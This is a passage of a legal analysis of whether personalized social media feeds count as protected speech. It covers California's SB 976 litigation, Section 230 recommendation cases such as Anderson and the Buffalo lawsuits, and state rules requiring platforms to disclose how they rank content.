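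The companies objected that moderation and personalization are too intertwined to separate. Davila disagreed, because each company's system applies its community standards before its models score the remaining posts. SB 976 does not touch that first step. A platform that has stopped using a teenager's viewing history can still delete, demote or label hate speech, so the law does not force it to publish what it would reject, as Florida tried to do to the *Miami Herald*. Davila also found that the standards work as a gate and do not depend on who is looking. They have what he called a "moral valence", since a rule against hate speech conveys that hate speech is bad, whereas a prediction that someone will finish a video conveys no such judgment.

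Meta replied that the *Moody* majority had said footnote 5 does not apply to Facebook, because Facebook's feed applies content standards. Davila read the majority as protecting the companies' moderation choices, but he did not accept that any feed that includes moderation is expressive as a whole. This is the stage-by-stage reading of the footnote, and it decides the case because nobody disputes that all three feeds include some moderation.

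The companies also pointed to the people who chose what the software maximizes and who monitor the results. Davila answered that human involvement cannot turn something inexpressive into a message, and that the companies had not shown that the goal of maximizing engagement is a message.

### Is a choice of weights a message?

Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, calls the decision "highly problematic". He argues in Calvert (2026), *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, that a platform seems to make an editorial choice when its programmers decide to show people what is likely to interest them. He accuses Davila of exploiting questions that the Supreme Court expressly declined to answer. He also doubts that constitutional protection should depend on whether a decision carries moral weight.

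Calvert is right on that last point. A newspaper editor who leads with a football result makes no moral judgment, yet *Tornillo* protects the decision. Davila relied on a Supreme Court statement that the First Amendment protects moral judgments about art and literature, but that doesn't mean other judgments are unprotected. Justice Alito's own example of an expressive compilation, a poetry anthology, involves no moral judgment.

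The mirror comparison also misdescribes the software. In the earlier example, changing the weight on comments reversed the order of posts A and B, although the user's predicted reactions stayed the same. A mirror would have shown the same image both times. The feed depends on the user's behaviour and on how the company chooses to value it, so a company that gives more weight to comments will show her a different feed from one that gives more weight to finished videos. YouTube says that it optimizes for long-term satisfaction, which requires somebody to decide what satisfaction is and how to measure it.

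This proves that the company makes a choice, but the companies need to prove more. A supermarket also chooses whether to arrange its shelves for profit or for speed, and few people would call the arrangement a statement. A ranking formula that gives comments a weight of ten applies that weight equally to posts for and against a tax. Users do not see the weight and could not work it out from their feeds. Under *Hurley*, a speaker does not need a neat theme, but the parade organizers in that case objected to what one particular group would say. The law in the California cases does not force any post on the companies, so they have no such objection.

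The companies can still argue that the law suppresses their own message. If "we think you will like this" is Meta's speech, SB 976 alters it, because Meta can hardly say that to a particular teenager without using anything it knows about her. A bookseller who tells a customer "you'd enjoy this one" is speaking. The companies' case depends on whether a recommendation is still their speech when nobody at the company has looked at the content or the user.

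Justice Barrett's examples help here but don't settle the question. When a platform writes a program to delete posts supporting a certain candidate, people have chosen the content and the program only finds it. In a feed that ranks by predicted reactions, people choose a rule about reactions, and the content that ranks highest may be something none of them had in mind. Davila could have rested his decision on this difference without requiring a moral judgment or denying that the company shapes the result. The distinction is weaker in practice because feeds rarely rely on predictions alone. Engineers also add rules for variety and signals of quality, and each addition makes the ranking look more like the result of a content policy. SB 976 would allow many of these additions, as long as they do not depend on information about the minor.

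The companies could make two further arguments on appeal. First, Davila took some of his reasoning, including the description of a feed as a "dumb pipe", from Alito's opinion in *Moody*, which only two other justices joined. Second, his ruling is in some tension with the Ninth Circuit. Davila wrote that the degree of human involvement cannot make an inexpressive feed expressive, while Nelson had written that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it implements human editorial directions. These statements are compatible only if setting an objective and its weights is not an editorial direction, and the Ninth Circuit has not said whether it is.

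### Data as the raw material of speech

The companies relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that restricted the information speakers used to choose their words, but not the words themselves. Pharmacies keep records of which doctor prescribed what. Data-mining firms bought these records and turned them into reports, which drug manufacturers used to prepare their sales representatives for visits to doctors. Vermont prohibited pharmacies from selling the information, and manufacturers from using it for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. The Court held that this burdened speech. The law disfavoured marketing, which is speech with a particular content, and the manufacturers as speakers.

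Like Vermont's law, SB 976 restricts using information about a person to decide what to show them, and lifts the restriction with consent (the doctor's in Vermont, the parent's in California). If Vermont could not defend its law as a mere rule about data, California should not be able to either.

Davila agreed that information about an audience can make a message more persuasive. But he pointed out that in *Sorrell* nobody doubted that there was a message. Vermont itself described detailers' work as marketing, and precedent already protected commercial speech, so the Court could go straight to the question of discrimination. A detailer who loses the prescription records still has a drug to recommend. The companies' feeds can contain anything, so in Davila's view the data do not sharpen a message that would exist without them.

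That way of distinguishing *Sorrell* depends on his finding that the feeds carry no message, so it fails if the finding is reversed on appeal. California could then distinguish *Sorrell* on another ground. Vermont's law singled out marketing, whereas SB 976 applies to a feed whatever its posts are about, and the Ninth Circuit has already held that SB 976's coverage is content-neutral. *Sorrell* would still prevent the state from arguing that a rule about data can never burden speech, but it would not by itself require strict scrutiny.

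### What minors can still find

The First Amendment also protects users' right to receive information, and the companies argued that SB 976 violates it by cutting minors off from videos they would want to watch. Davila replied that the law does not remove any videos, since minors can still search for anything that might have appeared in their personalized feed and follow its creator. The companies argued that this was unrealistic on a service like YouTube, which has 20 billion videos.

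The companies cited *United States v. Playboy* (2000), which concerned a federal law requiring cable operators to block the signals of sexually explicit channels completely for non-subscribers. Most operators complied by showing the programs only at night. Davila distinguished the case because viewers there could not watch the programs at all for two-thirds of the day, and because everyone agreed that the programs were protected speech, whereas the companies' curation is not.

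Davila's second ground is doubtful. The users' claim concerns the videos, which are their makers' speech whether or not the feed is expressive. A law could burden a teenager's access to those videos even if the company's ranking has no protection. Davila's first ground is better, because a video that anyone can find at any hour is much more available than a program shown only at night. Calvert, in *A California Showdown*, replies that minors lose the ability to receive lawful speech efficiently, and that the Supreme Court allows states to keep protected material from them only in narrow circumstances. Neither Calvert nor Davila says much about the teenager who doesn't know what to search for and may never come across a singer she hasn't heard of. A feed based on general popularity would show her some new things, though probably the same ones it shows everyone else.

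Meta made a related claim that it had its own right to spread other people's protected speech. Davila rejected it because, as he had already explained, he did not consider the personalized compilation itself protected.

### The appeal

Davila ended his order by noting that it was preliminary and that a fuller record might show that provisions he left in force are unconstitutional. It therefore matters whether the law is in force during an appeal, and Davila has changed his approach to that question. In January 2025, after his first ruling against NetChoice, he suspended the whole act for thirty days. He wrote, in the order as FindLaw reproduces it, that the law could fundamentally reorient the companies' relationship with their users and that there was great value in testing it on appeal first. The Ninth Circuit then kept the act suspended until it had decided that appeal.

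In August 2026 the companies asked for the same protection. Meta told the court that the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). This time Davila refused, finding that the companies had not shown that complying during the appeal would irreparably harm them, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported. Courts presume that even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom is irreparable, but a company cannot rely on that presumption without showing that its feed is speech.

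On September 10 the companies urged the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). California filed its answer on October 6. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling personalized feeds "habit-forming" and "addictive" and blaming them for a range of harms to children. Davila never had to weigh these arguments about why the state may restrict feeds. If the Ninth Circuit decides that the feeds are expressive, it will have to weigh them itself or send the case back for him to do so.

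### New York, and a different kind of data rule

New York passed a similar law before California did. Its SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, defines an addictive feed in almost the same words and also requires a parent's verifiable consent before a minor may have one. It sets no one-hour daily limit, but it bars notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without consent. The larger difference is that New York requires a company to use reasonable methods to establish that a user is not a minor before supplying a personalized feed, whereas California's law at first applied only if the company already knew the user was a minor. New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules for establishing age. Attorney General Letitia James proposed rules in September 2025, under which the act would apply to services whose users spend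 at least 20 percent of their time there on such feeds.

A decision on Davila's order would not bind New York courts, but judges there could hardly ignore it because the definitions are so similar. New York led 23 other states, including Texas, and the District of Columbia in supporting California before the Ninth Circuit in the NetChoice case. Texas had defended its power to stop platforms from demoting posts in *Moody*, and a ruling that personalized ranking is not speech would help it there too.

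A state can also restrict data based on the harm its use may do. California's 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code bars online businesses from using a child's personal information in ways they know, or have reason to know, are materially detrimental to the child's health or well-being. It also bars them from profiling children by default unless they can justify it. NetChoice had obtained an injunction against the entire statute, but in March 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out most of the injunction and upheld it for some of the restrictions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court voids most of injunction* (2026). The court again thought NetChoice unlikely to prove that the law is invalid on its face. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026) described the decision as a setback for a group that had been defeating age-verification laws around the country.

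The design code's standard of harm is more flexible than SB 976's list of permitted information, but it is harder to keep separate from speech. An engineer can check whether a feed complies with SB 976 by looking at which data enter the ranking, without watching the videos. To decide whether a feed is materially detrimental to a fourteen-year-old, someone may have to consider what the videos are about, because the same data and formula could produce a series of videos on extreme dieting or a series of piano lessons.

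## If a feed is speech, which duties on it can survive?

If the Ninth Circuit decides that personalized feeds are speech, California can still try to justify SB 976, and its chances will depend mostly on which test the judges apply. Strict scrutiny requires a state to use the least restrictive means available, and judges can usually think of a milder one. A law can survive intermediate scrutiny even if a milder alternative exists.

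A law can be content-based, and so face strict scrutiny, without naming a topic. In the NetChoice case over SB 976, Nelson explained that a law that depends on the function or purpose of speech can also be content-based if it indirectly singles out a topic. A law that treats speakers differently faces strict scrutiny only if the difference reflects a preference about content.

Several rulings in the Congressional Research Service report show how much a duty's survival depends on the test a court applies. Texas required platforms to filter out material that promotes self-harm, drug abuse or bullying to minors. A trial court called the duty "as content based as it gets", applied strict scrutiny and blocked it. A court in Arkansas also applied strict scrutiny and blocked a statute that made platforms liable if a minor attempted suicide after seeing content that advocated it.

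Even a content-neutral law can fail intermediate scrutiny if it restricts too much speech or the state has too little evidence of harm. A Mississippi law failed because it kept minors without a parent's consent away from everything on social media, harmful or not. A Louisiana ban on showing minors advertisements chosen from their personal information failed both intermediate and strict scrutiny. The court doubted that targeted advertising in particular harms minors, and it noted that the state could have let them opt out.

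### Like counts and private accounts

The Ninth Circuit treated two default settings in SB 976 very differently, although both protect the same minors and a parent can switch off either. One hid the number of likes, shares and other reactions to a post. The other puts a minor's account in private mode, so that only connected users can see or respond to what the minor posts.

Nelson held that the like-count rule was content-based because it applied according to the information a platform conveyed. A platform could show a minor a post, and could presumably tell her that other people had reacted to it, but not how many. The rule failed strict scrutiny because California could instead have encouraged companies to offer voluntary filters for like counts, or taught parents and children to use them.

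NetChoice argued that the private-mode rule also deserved strict scrutiny because it depends on who is speaking. Nelson answered that a connected user and a stranger can write the same message, and the rule ignores what either says. Applying intermediate scrutiny, he accepted the state's reasoning that minors will spend less time on the app if they cannot seek a worldwide audience's approval. He did not think it mattered that minors could still talk to strangers on other services, or that the rule applied regardless of why a minor used the platform.

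Private mode restricts more speech than the like-count rule did. A fifteen-year-old who posts a poem in private mode loses every reader she is not already connected to, whereas hiding her like count removes only one number. The state could have relied on filters and education instead, but intermediate scrutiny does not require it to prefer them. The two rules were treated differently because they drew different kinds of distinctions.

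Nelson had already held that SB 976's definition of an addictive feed is content-neutral, which points to intermediate scrutiny for the feed rule. But the companies could use his reasoning on like counts to argue against this. They say that by personalizing a feed, they tell users, in effect, "we think you will find this interesting". If that is speech, the feed rule stops them from telling a minor one particular thing about a post, much as the like-count rule did. California could answer that the feed rule limits the data used in ranking, whatever the posts are about, and does not prohibit any statement. That seems the better view, since a platform could still print those words above a popular video, but the Ninth Circuit has not considered the point.

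### A change of owner

In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to give up control of the American service. If it did not, the law barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok. The law did not specify what TikTok should show, but it affected ranking because a new owner could not cooperate with ByteDance in running the recommendation algorithm.

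The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law was subject to First Amendment scrutiny. They noted that they had never treated a rule about who controls a company as a direct regulation of expression, but accepted that effectively banning a platform with 170 million American users would burden those users' speech.

The Court considered the law content-neutral because neither its terms nor the justification the Court relied on concerned what anyone said on TikTok. That justification was the government's fear that China could use ByteDance to collect sensitive information about Americans, a danger that did not depend on the content of the app's videos. TikTok objected that a law naming one speaker should face strict scrutiny. The Court replied that TikTok's size and its exposure to a foreign adversary's control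 justified treating it differently. TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing, but under intermediate scrutiny Congress did not have to choose them.

The government's second reason for the law was its fear that China could secretly alter what the algorithm shows Americans. TikTok argued that this was an objection to content and tainted the whole law. The Court did not decide the issue, because it found that Congress would have passed the law even if its only aim had been to protect data. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was pleased that his colleagues had not endorsed the second reason. He wrote, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" Justice Sonia Sotomayor saw no need merely to assume that the First Amendment applied, because she thought precedent, including *Moody*, had already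 made that clear.

The decision therefore does little to help a state that dislikes what a feed promotes. If Congress had relied only on the fear of manipulation, the government would have had to explain how its aim differed from Texas's wish to correct the mix of opinions on social media. It could have argued that a foreign government has no First Amendment right to edit an American feed, as Justice Barrett had hinted in *Moody*. The Court never had to rule on that argument.

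### Coverage by feature

A 2024 Florida law, separate from the moderation law that reached the Supreme Court, bars platforms from maintaining accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. It covers only platforms that use algorithms to select content by analysing users' data, have young users who spend long hours on them, and have at least one "addictive feature": infinite scroll, push notifications, like counts, autoplay or live streaming.

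In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit allowed Florida to enforce the law while an appeal continued. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judges held that a definition based on features is not content-based and applied "the more forgiving intermediate scrutiny". They thought the law would probably survive that test because minors can still use social media services that lack the listed features. Florida's list has no exemptions like those for news and sports that triggered strict scrutiny of Virginia's time limit.

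Florida's list includes like counts, which help determine whether a thirteen-year-old may have an account at all. The Eleventh Circuit raised no objection to that use, although California's rule hiding like counts from minors failed strict scrutiny in another court. Neither court binds the other, and the Eleventh Circuit has not ruled on a direct ban, but the two rulings suggest that a legislature may be able to discourage a feature it could not prohibit. A state could do the same with ranking by attaching duties to any service with a personalized feed, as Florida partly does, without dictating the order of posts.

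This approach makes the law less targeted. Florida's rule denies a thirteen-year-old an account for the whole platform, including the parts that have nothing to do with scrolling or autoplay, and courts may ask whether that is more than the problem requires. Mississippi's loss shows that a law can fail intermediate scrutiny because it is too broad.

### Designs and the harm they do

A 2025 Arkansas statute barred platforms from using any design, algorithm or feature that they knew, or should have known, causes a user to buy a controlled substance, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. In *NetChoice v. Griffin* (2025), the state argued that the statute was content-neutral because liability depended on the result, regardless of what the user had seen.

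The federal trial court rejected that argument for the first three results. To avoid causing eating disorders, a platform might have to change which posts it shows or how it ranks them, for example by demoting videos about dieting. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the statute too broad, because platforms would have to suppress lawful speech that harms only unusually susceptible people. It also found the statute too narrow, because it did not restrict similar speech in other media.

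Addiction was harder to classify, since a user can become addicted whatever the feed contains. The court thought infinite scroll was not expressive, and that banning it was probably constitutional because users could easily reach the same speech through a button that loads more posts. Buttons for liking, sharing and commenting were different, because people speak through them, and banning them to protect the users who get addicted would burden everyone else. The court blocked the addiction rule too, without choosing a level of scrutiny, because it thought the rule would fail under either one. An appeal is now before the Eighth Circuit.

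Ranking resembles both kinds of feature. Like infinite scroll, it affects how users reach posts, and changing the order removes no posts from the service. But reordering a feed changes what people see far more than adding a "load more" button does, since few users reach the bottom. A ban on engagement-based ranking that relied on the infinite-scroll reasoning would have to address that difference.

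Vermont's statute tries to solve the problem in its text. The Congressional Research Service reports that it bars covered businesses from using minors' data in ways that cause reasonably foreseeable emotional distress, but that the content a minor views cannot establish the distress. The exclusion should keep a court from treating the law as a rule about harmful posts. It may also make the duty hard to enforce, because a teenager would have to show that the use of her data, and not the content it led her to see, caused her distress.

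A rule based on harm can also fail before a court reaches the question of scrutiny. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that California's ban on using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child was probably too vague. A company would have to judge the effect on each child, and an official who disliked certain content could use such a loose standard against companies that showed it.

### Section 230 and a video on the For You page

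People who believe a feed injured them can also sue under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and the sale of defective products. Platforms can then defend themselves with Section 230 as well as the First Amendment. Section 230 bars treating a company that offers an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

*Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (Lindley, 2025) traces Section 230 to a 1995 New York ruling that the online service Prodigy was liable for a user's defamatory statements. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had voluntarily screened some offensive posts. Congress reversed that result the following year. Courts usually grant Section 230 immunity if the defendant provides an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. A company loses the immunity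 if it helped create or develop the information.

Before *Moody*, federal appeals courts had generally declined to treat recommending content as creating it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that Facebook did not become the developer of posts by using an algorithm to match them to users. The Fourth Circuit agreed in 2025 in a suit over the murder of nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, comparing Facebook's algorithm to editors deciding which articles go on the front page.

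Section 230 immunity can also override state statutes. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit kept Texas's filtering duty blocked on that ground, without deciding whether the duty violated the First Amendment. Calvert (2026) welcomed the result in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred* but warned that Judge James Ho's dissent would undermine the protection.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) went the other way. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died while imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended on her For You page, and her mother sued. The Third Circuit, ruling less than two months after *Moody*, reasoned that a platform's curated feed is its own expression. Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides, so it did not protect TikTok's recommendation. The court limited its holding to videos that TikTok promotes unprompted, and suggested that it might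 have ruled differently if Nylah had found the video by searching.

If courts generally followed *Anderson*, a platform that relied on *Moody* to persuade a judge that its ranking was speech would lose its Section 230 immunity for the results of that ranking.

A recommended video can be both the platform's speech and the user's, though the reasoning assumes it must be one or the other. When a newspaper prints a reader's letter on its front page, the editor chose the placement, but the reader still wrote the letter. Similarly, a feed can be TikTok's speech as a compilation while each video remains its maker's. It then matters whether the plaintiff objects to the placement or to the video. Nylah's mother objected to TikTok's decision to place this particular video in front of a child, and nobody could judge that decision without considering what the video showed.

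The Third Circuit did not hold TikTok liable or decide whether the First Amendment would protect the recommendation. Lindley points out that TikTok had not raised that defence.

### The Buffalo lawsuits

In May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives of the victims sued Meta, YouTube, Reddit and other companies, claiming that their recommendation algorithms had addicted the teenage gunman to racist and violent material and radicalized him. In July 2025 the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court, voted three to two to dismiss the claims.

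Writing for the majority, Lindley refused to follow *Anderson*. If recommending a post made it the platform's own speech, he reasoned, Facebook would be liable for every defamatory post it ranks, which is the result Congress passed Section 230 to prevent. He added that the families would lose even if *Anderson* were right, because the recommendations would then be expressive activity protected under *Moody*. He called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition for the companies, and thought that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protected them.

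The families relied on footnote 5 of *Moody*. Lindley answered that they had accused the companies of choosing material to maximize the shooter's engagement, not of running a feed that responds "solely" to users' behaviour. Judge Davila drew the opposite conclusion in California a year later, treating the pursuit of engagement as a reason to deny that a feed carries any message. In Florida, Judge Hinkle wrote in June 2026 that the platforms before him use "mixed curation", part human discretion and part algorithm, and that the First Amendment applies to it. All three courts considered much the same kind of feed, but only Davila separated the scoring from the rest of it.

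Lindley's second ground is less secure than his first. He treated First Amendment protection as enough to end the case, but courts can impose liability for protected speech if the rule survives the appropriate level of scrutiny. He never said which level a tort rule would face, and a judge who accepted *Anderson* would still have to decide that.

The two dissenters, in an opinion by Justice Nowak, thought the families were complaining mainly about product design. The families cited notifications through the night, weak parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account, none of which depends on what users post. The dissenters also argued that a feed that pushes different content to each user is creating or developing information, so the immunity would not apply. The majority replied that nobody could plausibly claim the gunman would have killed Black people if he had been addicted to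 cat videos. That is a powerful answer in this case, but it would be a poor answer to a teenager who sued because a feed kept her awake, since cat videos could also keep her awake.

On November 23, 2026, the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, dismissed the claims by a 4–3 vote (Peltz 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, Associated Press). The majority did not adopt Lindley's reasoning for Meta, YouTube and Reddit, but held that the shooting was not a foreseeable consequence of how these companies had designed their platforms. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, notes that a footnote limits the ruling to cases in which the features allegedly harmed the attacker rather than the people suing.

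Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, had little doubt that a young user could link a platform's design to harm to her mental health. She also questioned the rule that Section 230 covers "traditional editorial functions", which she thought did little to settle whether what modern platforms do is such a function. New York's highest court has therefore left open whether either protection covers recommendations.

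The Knight First Amendment Institute had offered the judges a position between *Anderson* and Lindley's. According to the Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), its brief argued that platforms should be immune for recommendations unless they materially contribute to the alleged illegality in a way that goes beyond amplifying speech. Platforms would get no immunity for harmful design decisions that a court can separate from publishing. That reading fits *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Snap had made the filter itself, and the claim did not depend on anyone's messages. But the Institute's reading would protect most ranking, because plaintiffs who sue over a feed usually object to amplification.

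### Whose choices does TikTok's feed express?

In October 2024, fourteen attorneys general sued TikTok in their own courts, alleging that it harmed young users and was deceptive about the harm. TikTok has argued that its recommendations are protected speech. In *TikTok After Moody*, Zhao counts at least ten attorneys general who have defeated the company's motions to dismiss.

Only some of those rulings concern ranking. Illinois alleged that the For You algorithm pursues engagement without regard to what the videos are about, and in June 2025 the judge held that *Moody* had "explicitly excluded" such a claim. A New York judge said the state was challenging the user's editorial choices, not TikTok's. In North Carolina, the judge inferred from the complaint that a reasonable person would take the feed to reflect the user's choices rather than the creative expression of TikTok's parent company.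 Judges in several other states never reached the issue because they treated the claims as concerning either features such as endless scroll or false statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

At this stage a judge must accept the complaint's facts as true, so these rulings establish only that a state can win if its description of the software is right. Zhao defends the rulings with a test of whether a recommender expresses its maker's preferences. In his view, it does if it ranks videos by their own features, such as subject or length, but not if it uses only how people have reacted to them. Illinois alleges that the software in its case does the latter.

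The test has the advantage that engineers could apply it by reading the code. TikTok might well pass it, though. A new video has no record of reactions, so a recommender usually needs information about the video itself to decide who should see it first. If evidence at trial shows that TikTok uses a video's subject in this way, Illinois would have to argue that the feature serves only to predict engagement, and could no longer win easily under Zhao's test. The test also creates an odd incentive, since a company could gain constitutional protection by adding one content signal to its formula.

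The large verdicts of 2026 have mostly left the status of ranking undecided. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective design, and in June the judge rejected their Section 230 defence because the verdict rested on design features, not content. On August 6, a New Mexico court went further in the state's case against Meta and held that Section 230 does not protect algorithms, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell.

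That ruling came one day after Davila held that the companies' personalized feeds were probably not speech. Crowell had expected a trade-off in which software outside the immunity counts as the platform's expression, and still argues that a feed that only mirrors users should keep the immunity. That would be consistent, because such a feed adds nothing of the platform's own, but no rule requires a New Mexico court and a federal court in California to agree. A platform could now have neither immunity nor speech protection, although Lindley had written that this could never happen.

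The companies may also have to wait longer to find out whether Section 230 protects them. Lindley thought judges should apply it at the earliest possible stage, to spare platforms the cost of litigation. But in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's early appeal in the federal social media addiction cases. The court held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued, Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reported.

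## Can a platform be made to explain its ranking?

A law that leaves the feed alone and only requires the company to describe it is still subject to the First Amendment. An order to publish a statement compels speech, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such orders. This would be true even if every judge agreed with Judge Davila that personalized feeds carry no message, because the company's description of its feed would still be speech.

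### The exception for plain facts

Few required labels would survive strict scrutiny, but the Supreme Court set a more lenient test for them in *Zauderer* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, and Ohio disciplined him for not adding that they might still owe court costs. The Court sided with the state on that point, reasoning that an advertiser has little interest in withholding facts about his own terms. A state may therefore require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Other rules on commercial speech generally face intermediate scrutiny.

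*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed the exception. California required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost services available from the state, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice did not describe the clinics' own services and abortion is a controversial subject. Unlicensed centres had to state in their advertisements that they were unlicensed, in as many as thirteen languages. This requirement failed even under *Zauderer* because the notice could drown out the advertisement.

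Judges still disagree about when the *Zauderer* exception applies. According to the Congressional Research Service, some look at whether the business's own speech is commercial, others at whether the required words are, and others at what the state is trying to achieve. They also disagree about whether a controversial subject makes a fact about it controversial. A commentary from the think tank AEI argues that *Zauderer* was about misleading fee advertisements and has little to do with reports on content moderation. Justice Thomas wrote in *Moody* that the Court should reconsider the exception.

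### Explaining every decision

The Texas and Florida laws in *Moody* required platforms to tell users why they had removed their posts. Both appeals courts tested that duty under *Zauderer*. The Eleventh Circuit thought Florida's version unduly burdensome because platforms remove millions of posts a day, and a court could award damages for each explanation it found insufficiently thorough. A platform facing that risk might stop removing posts it would rather not carry. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas version, holding that the platforms had to show a burden on protected speech, not just the expense of complying. Since it had already decided that moderation is not speech, it saw little protected speech that the duty could chill. Texas's law also provided for injunctions, whereas Florida's allowed large damages.

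*Moody* set aside both judgments without choosing between them. The majority indicated that *Zauderer* supplies the test, and told the lower courts to ask, for each service the laws cover, whether the explanations unduly burden expression. Sieff, Kumar and Gossett (2024) note in *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* that the decision did not focus on the duty to explain. But the majority rejected the Fifth Circuit's premise that moderation is not speech, which makes the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning easier to defend. Justice Alito made the best counter-argument, pointing out that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires similar disclosures and that complying does not seem to have unduly burdened the platforms' speech in Europe.

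A duty to explain individual rankings would be far more burdensome than a duty to explain removals. Each time a user opens X's For You timeline, the software considers about 1,700 posts and ranks most of them low or doesn't show them. No company could write a reason for each post, and automatically generated reasons would all repeat the same formula. A workable ranking disclosure therefore has to describe the system as a whole.

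The Eleventh Circuit was much more willing to allow disclosure requirements of that kind. It let Florida require platforms to publish their moderation standards and tell users how many people had viewed their posts, reasoning that users trade their data and attention for the service and may be told the terms. The Supreme Court did not review that part of the ruling, but vacated it along with the rest of the judgment.

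### When a report becomes an opinion

California's Assembly Bill 587 went further, requiring social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to report to the state attorney general twice a year. Companies had to disclose whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment, foreign interference in politics and, after an amendment, the distribution of controlled substances. They also had to report how many posts were flagged in each category, how many of those they had demoted, and how often users had viewed them. A company that left out or misstated something material could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

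The trial court applied *Zauderer* because the law required companies only to report policies they already had. In the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith accepted that the law might be a transparency measure but asked, "transparency into what?" He answered that it would reveal a company's views on some of the most disputed subjects in politics. To define misinformation, for example, a company has to take a position on whether the term covers posts alleging election fraud. Smith reasoned that writing that position into a moderation policy does not make it commercial speech. Otherwise, a state could make a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations on the ground that some customers would like to know.

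The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the reports could survive it. Smith suggested that the state could have asked whether a company moderates certain categories without making it define them, but he did not say such a law would be valid. California gave up the category reports in March 2025, when it agreed to a judgment that permanently blocks them.

Less than three weeks before *X Corp.*, the same three judges ruled on the impact assessments in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. Before launching a service that children were likely to use, a business had to assess eight factors, including whether its design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", and write a timed plan to reduce any risk it found. California argued that this concerned data management, and that a company could assess the risk of exposure without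 deciding which material was harmful. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument using the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more posts about them. The court reasoned that a company could not assess whether the feed put her at risk without deciding which of those posts were harmful. The duty also made the company act as a censor for the state, since it had to reduce the risk as well as describe it. The confidentiality of the reports made no difference. The injunction against the assessments was still in force in March 2026, according to the later opinion that FindLaw reproduces.

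Neither ruling rejected all reporting requirements. The judges who ruled on the assessments contrasted them with a California privacy rule that makes large businesses publish how many requests to delete or correct data they receive. They called that information purely factual. They also left open whether a state could require a shorter assessment of whether a product uses design features to keep children using it longer. *X Corp.* likewise did not decide whether California may require companies to file their terms of service and describe how they enforce them. That part of the law stayed in force, but Eric Goldman, in his blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), thinks it also has serious constitutional defects.

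The Second Circuit made much the same distinction in 2025, in a case over a New York statute that requires social networks to publish a policy on hateful conduct. The court said that networks' policies may be controversial, but "the fact that they are what they are is not". A law that left the policy's substance to the networks could therefore pass under *Zauderer*, but one that made them build their policies around the state's definition of hateful conduct would fail even intermediate scrutiny. The judges asked New York's highest court which kind of law this was, and in June 2026 it answered that networks need not refer to the state's definition.

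The courts upheld duties to reveal what a company had already decided to tell its users, but struck down duties to answer questions that the state had framed around contested subjects. This distinction cannot be one between facts and opinions in general, because terms of service contain plenty of opinions. A value function falls between these cases. It already exists and does not name any subject, but most companies have never chosen to disclose it.

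### Minnesota asks about ranking

Minnesota has come closest to requiring platforms to disclose their ranking formulas. Its Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024, took effect on July 1, 2025. Under the Minnesota Statutes' *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), a platform must explain on its website how it assesses the quality of content and users' expressed preferences, and how it weights those assessments "in relation to other signals" in its ranking system. It must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including how the experiment affected the amount of content they saw that they considered low quality or that broke the platform's rules. Finally, it must publish usage figures, such as time spent by users at eight points from the 10th to the 99.9th percentile.

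The act does not plainly require numbers. A platform could write that a user's request to see less of something counts for more than a like, which explains a weighting without giving its numerical value. A court that wanted to avoid the harder constitutional question could accept that reading.

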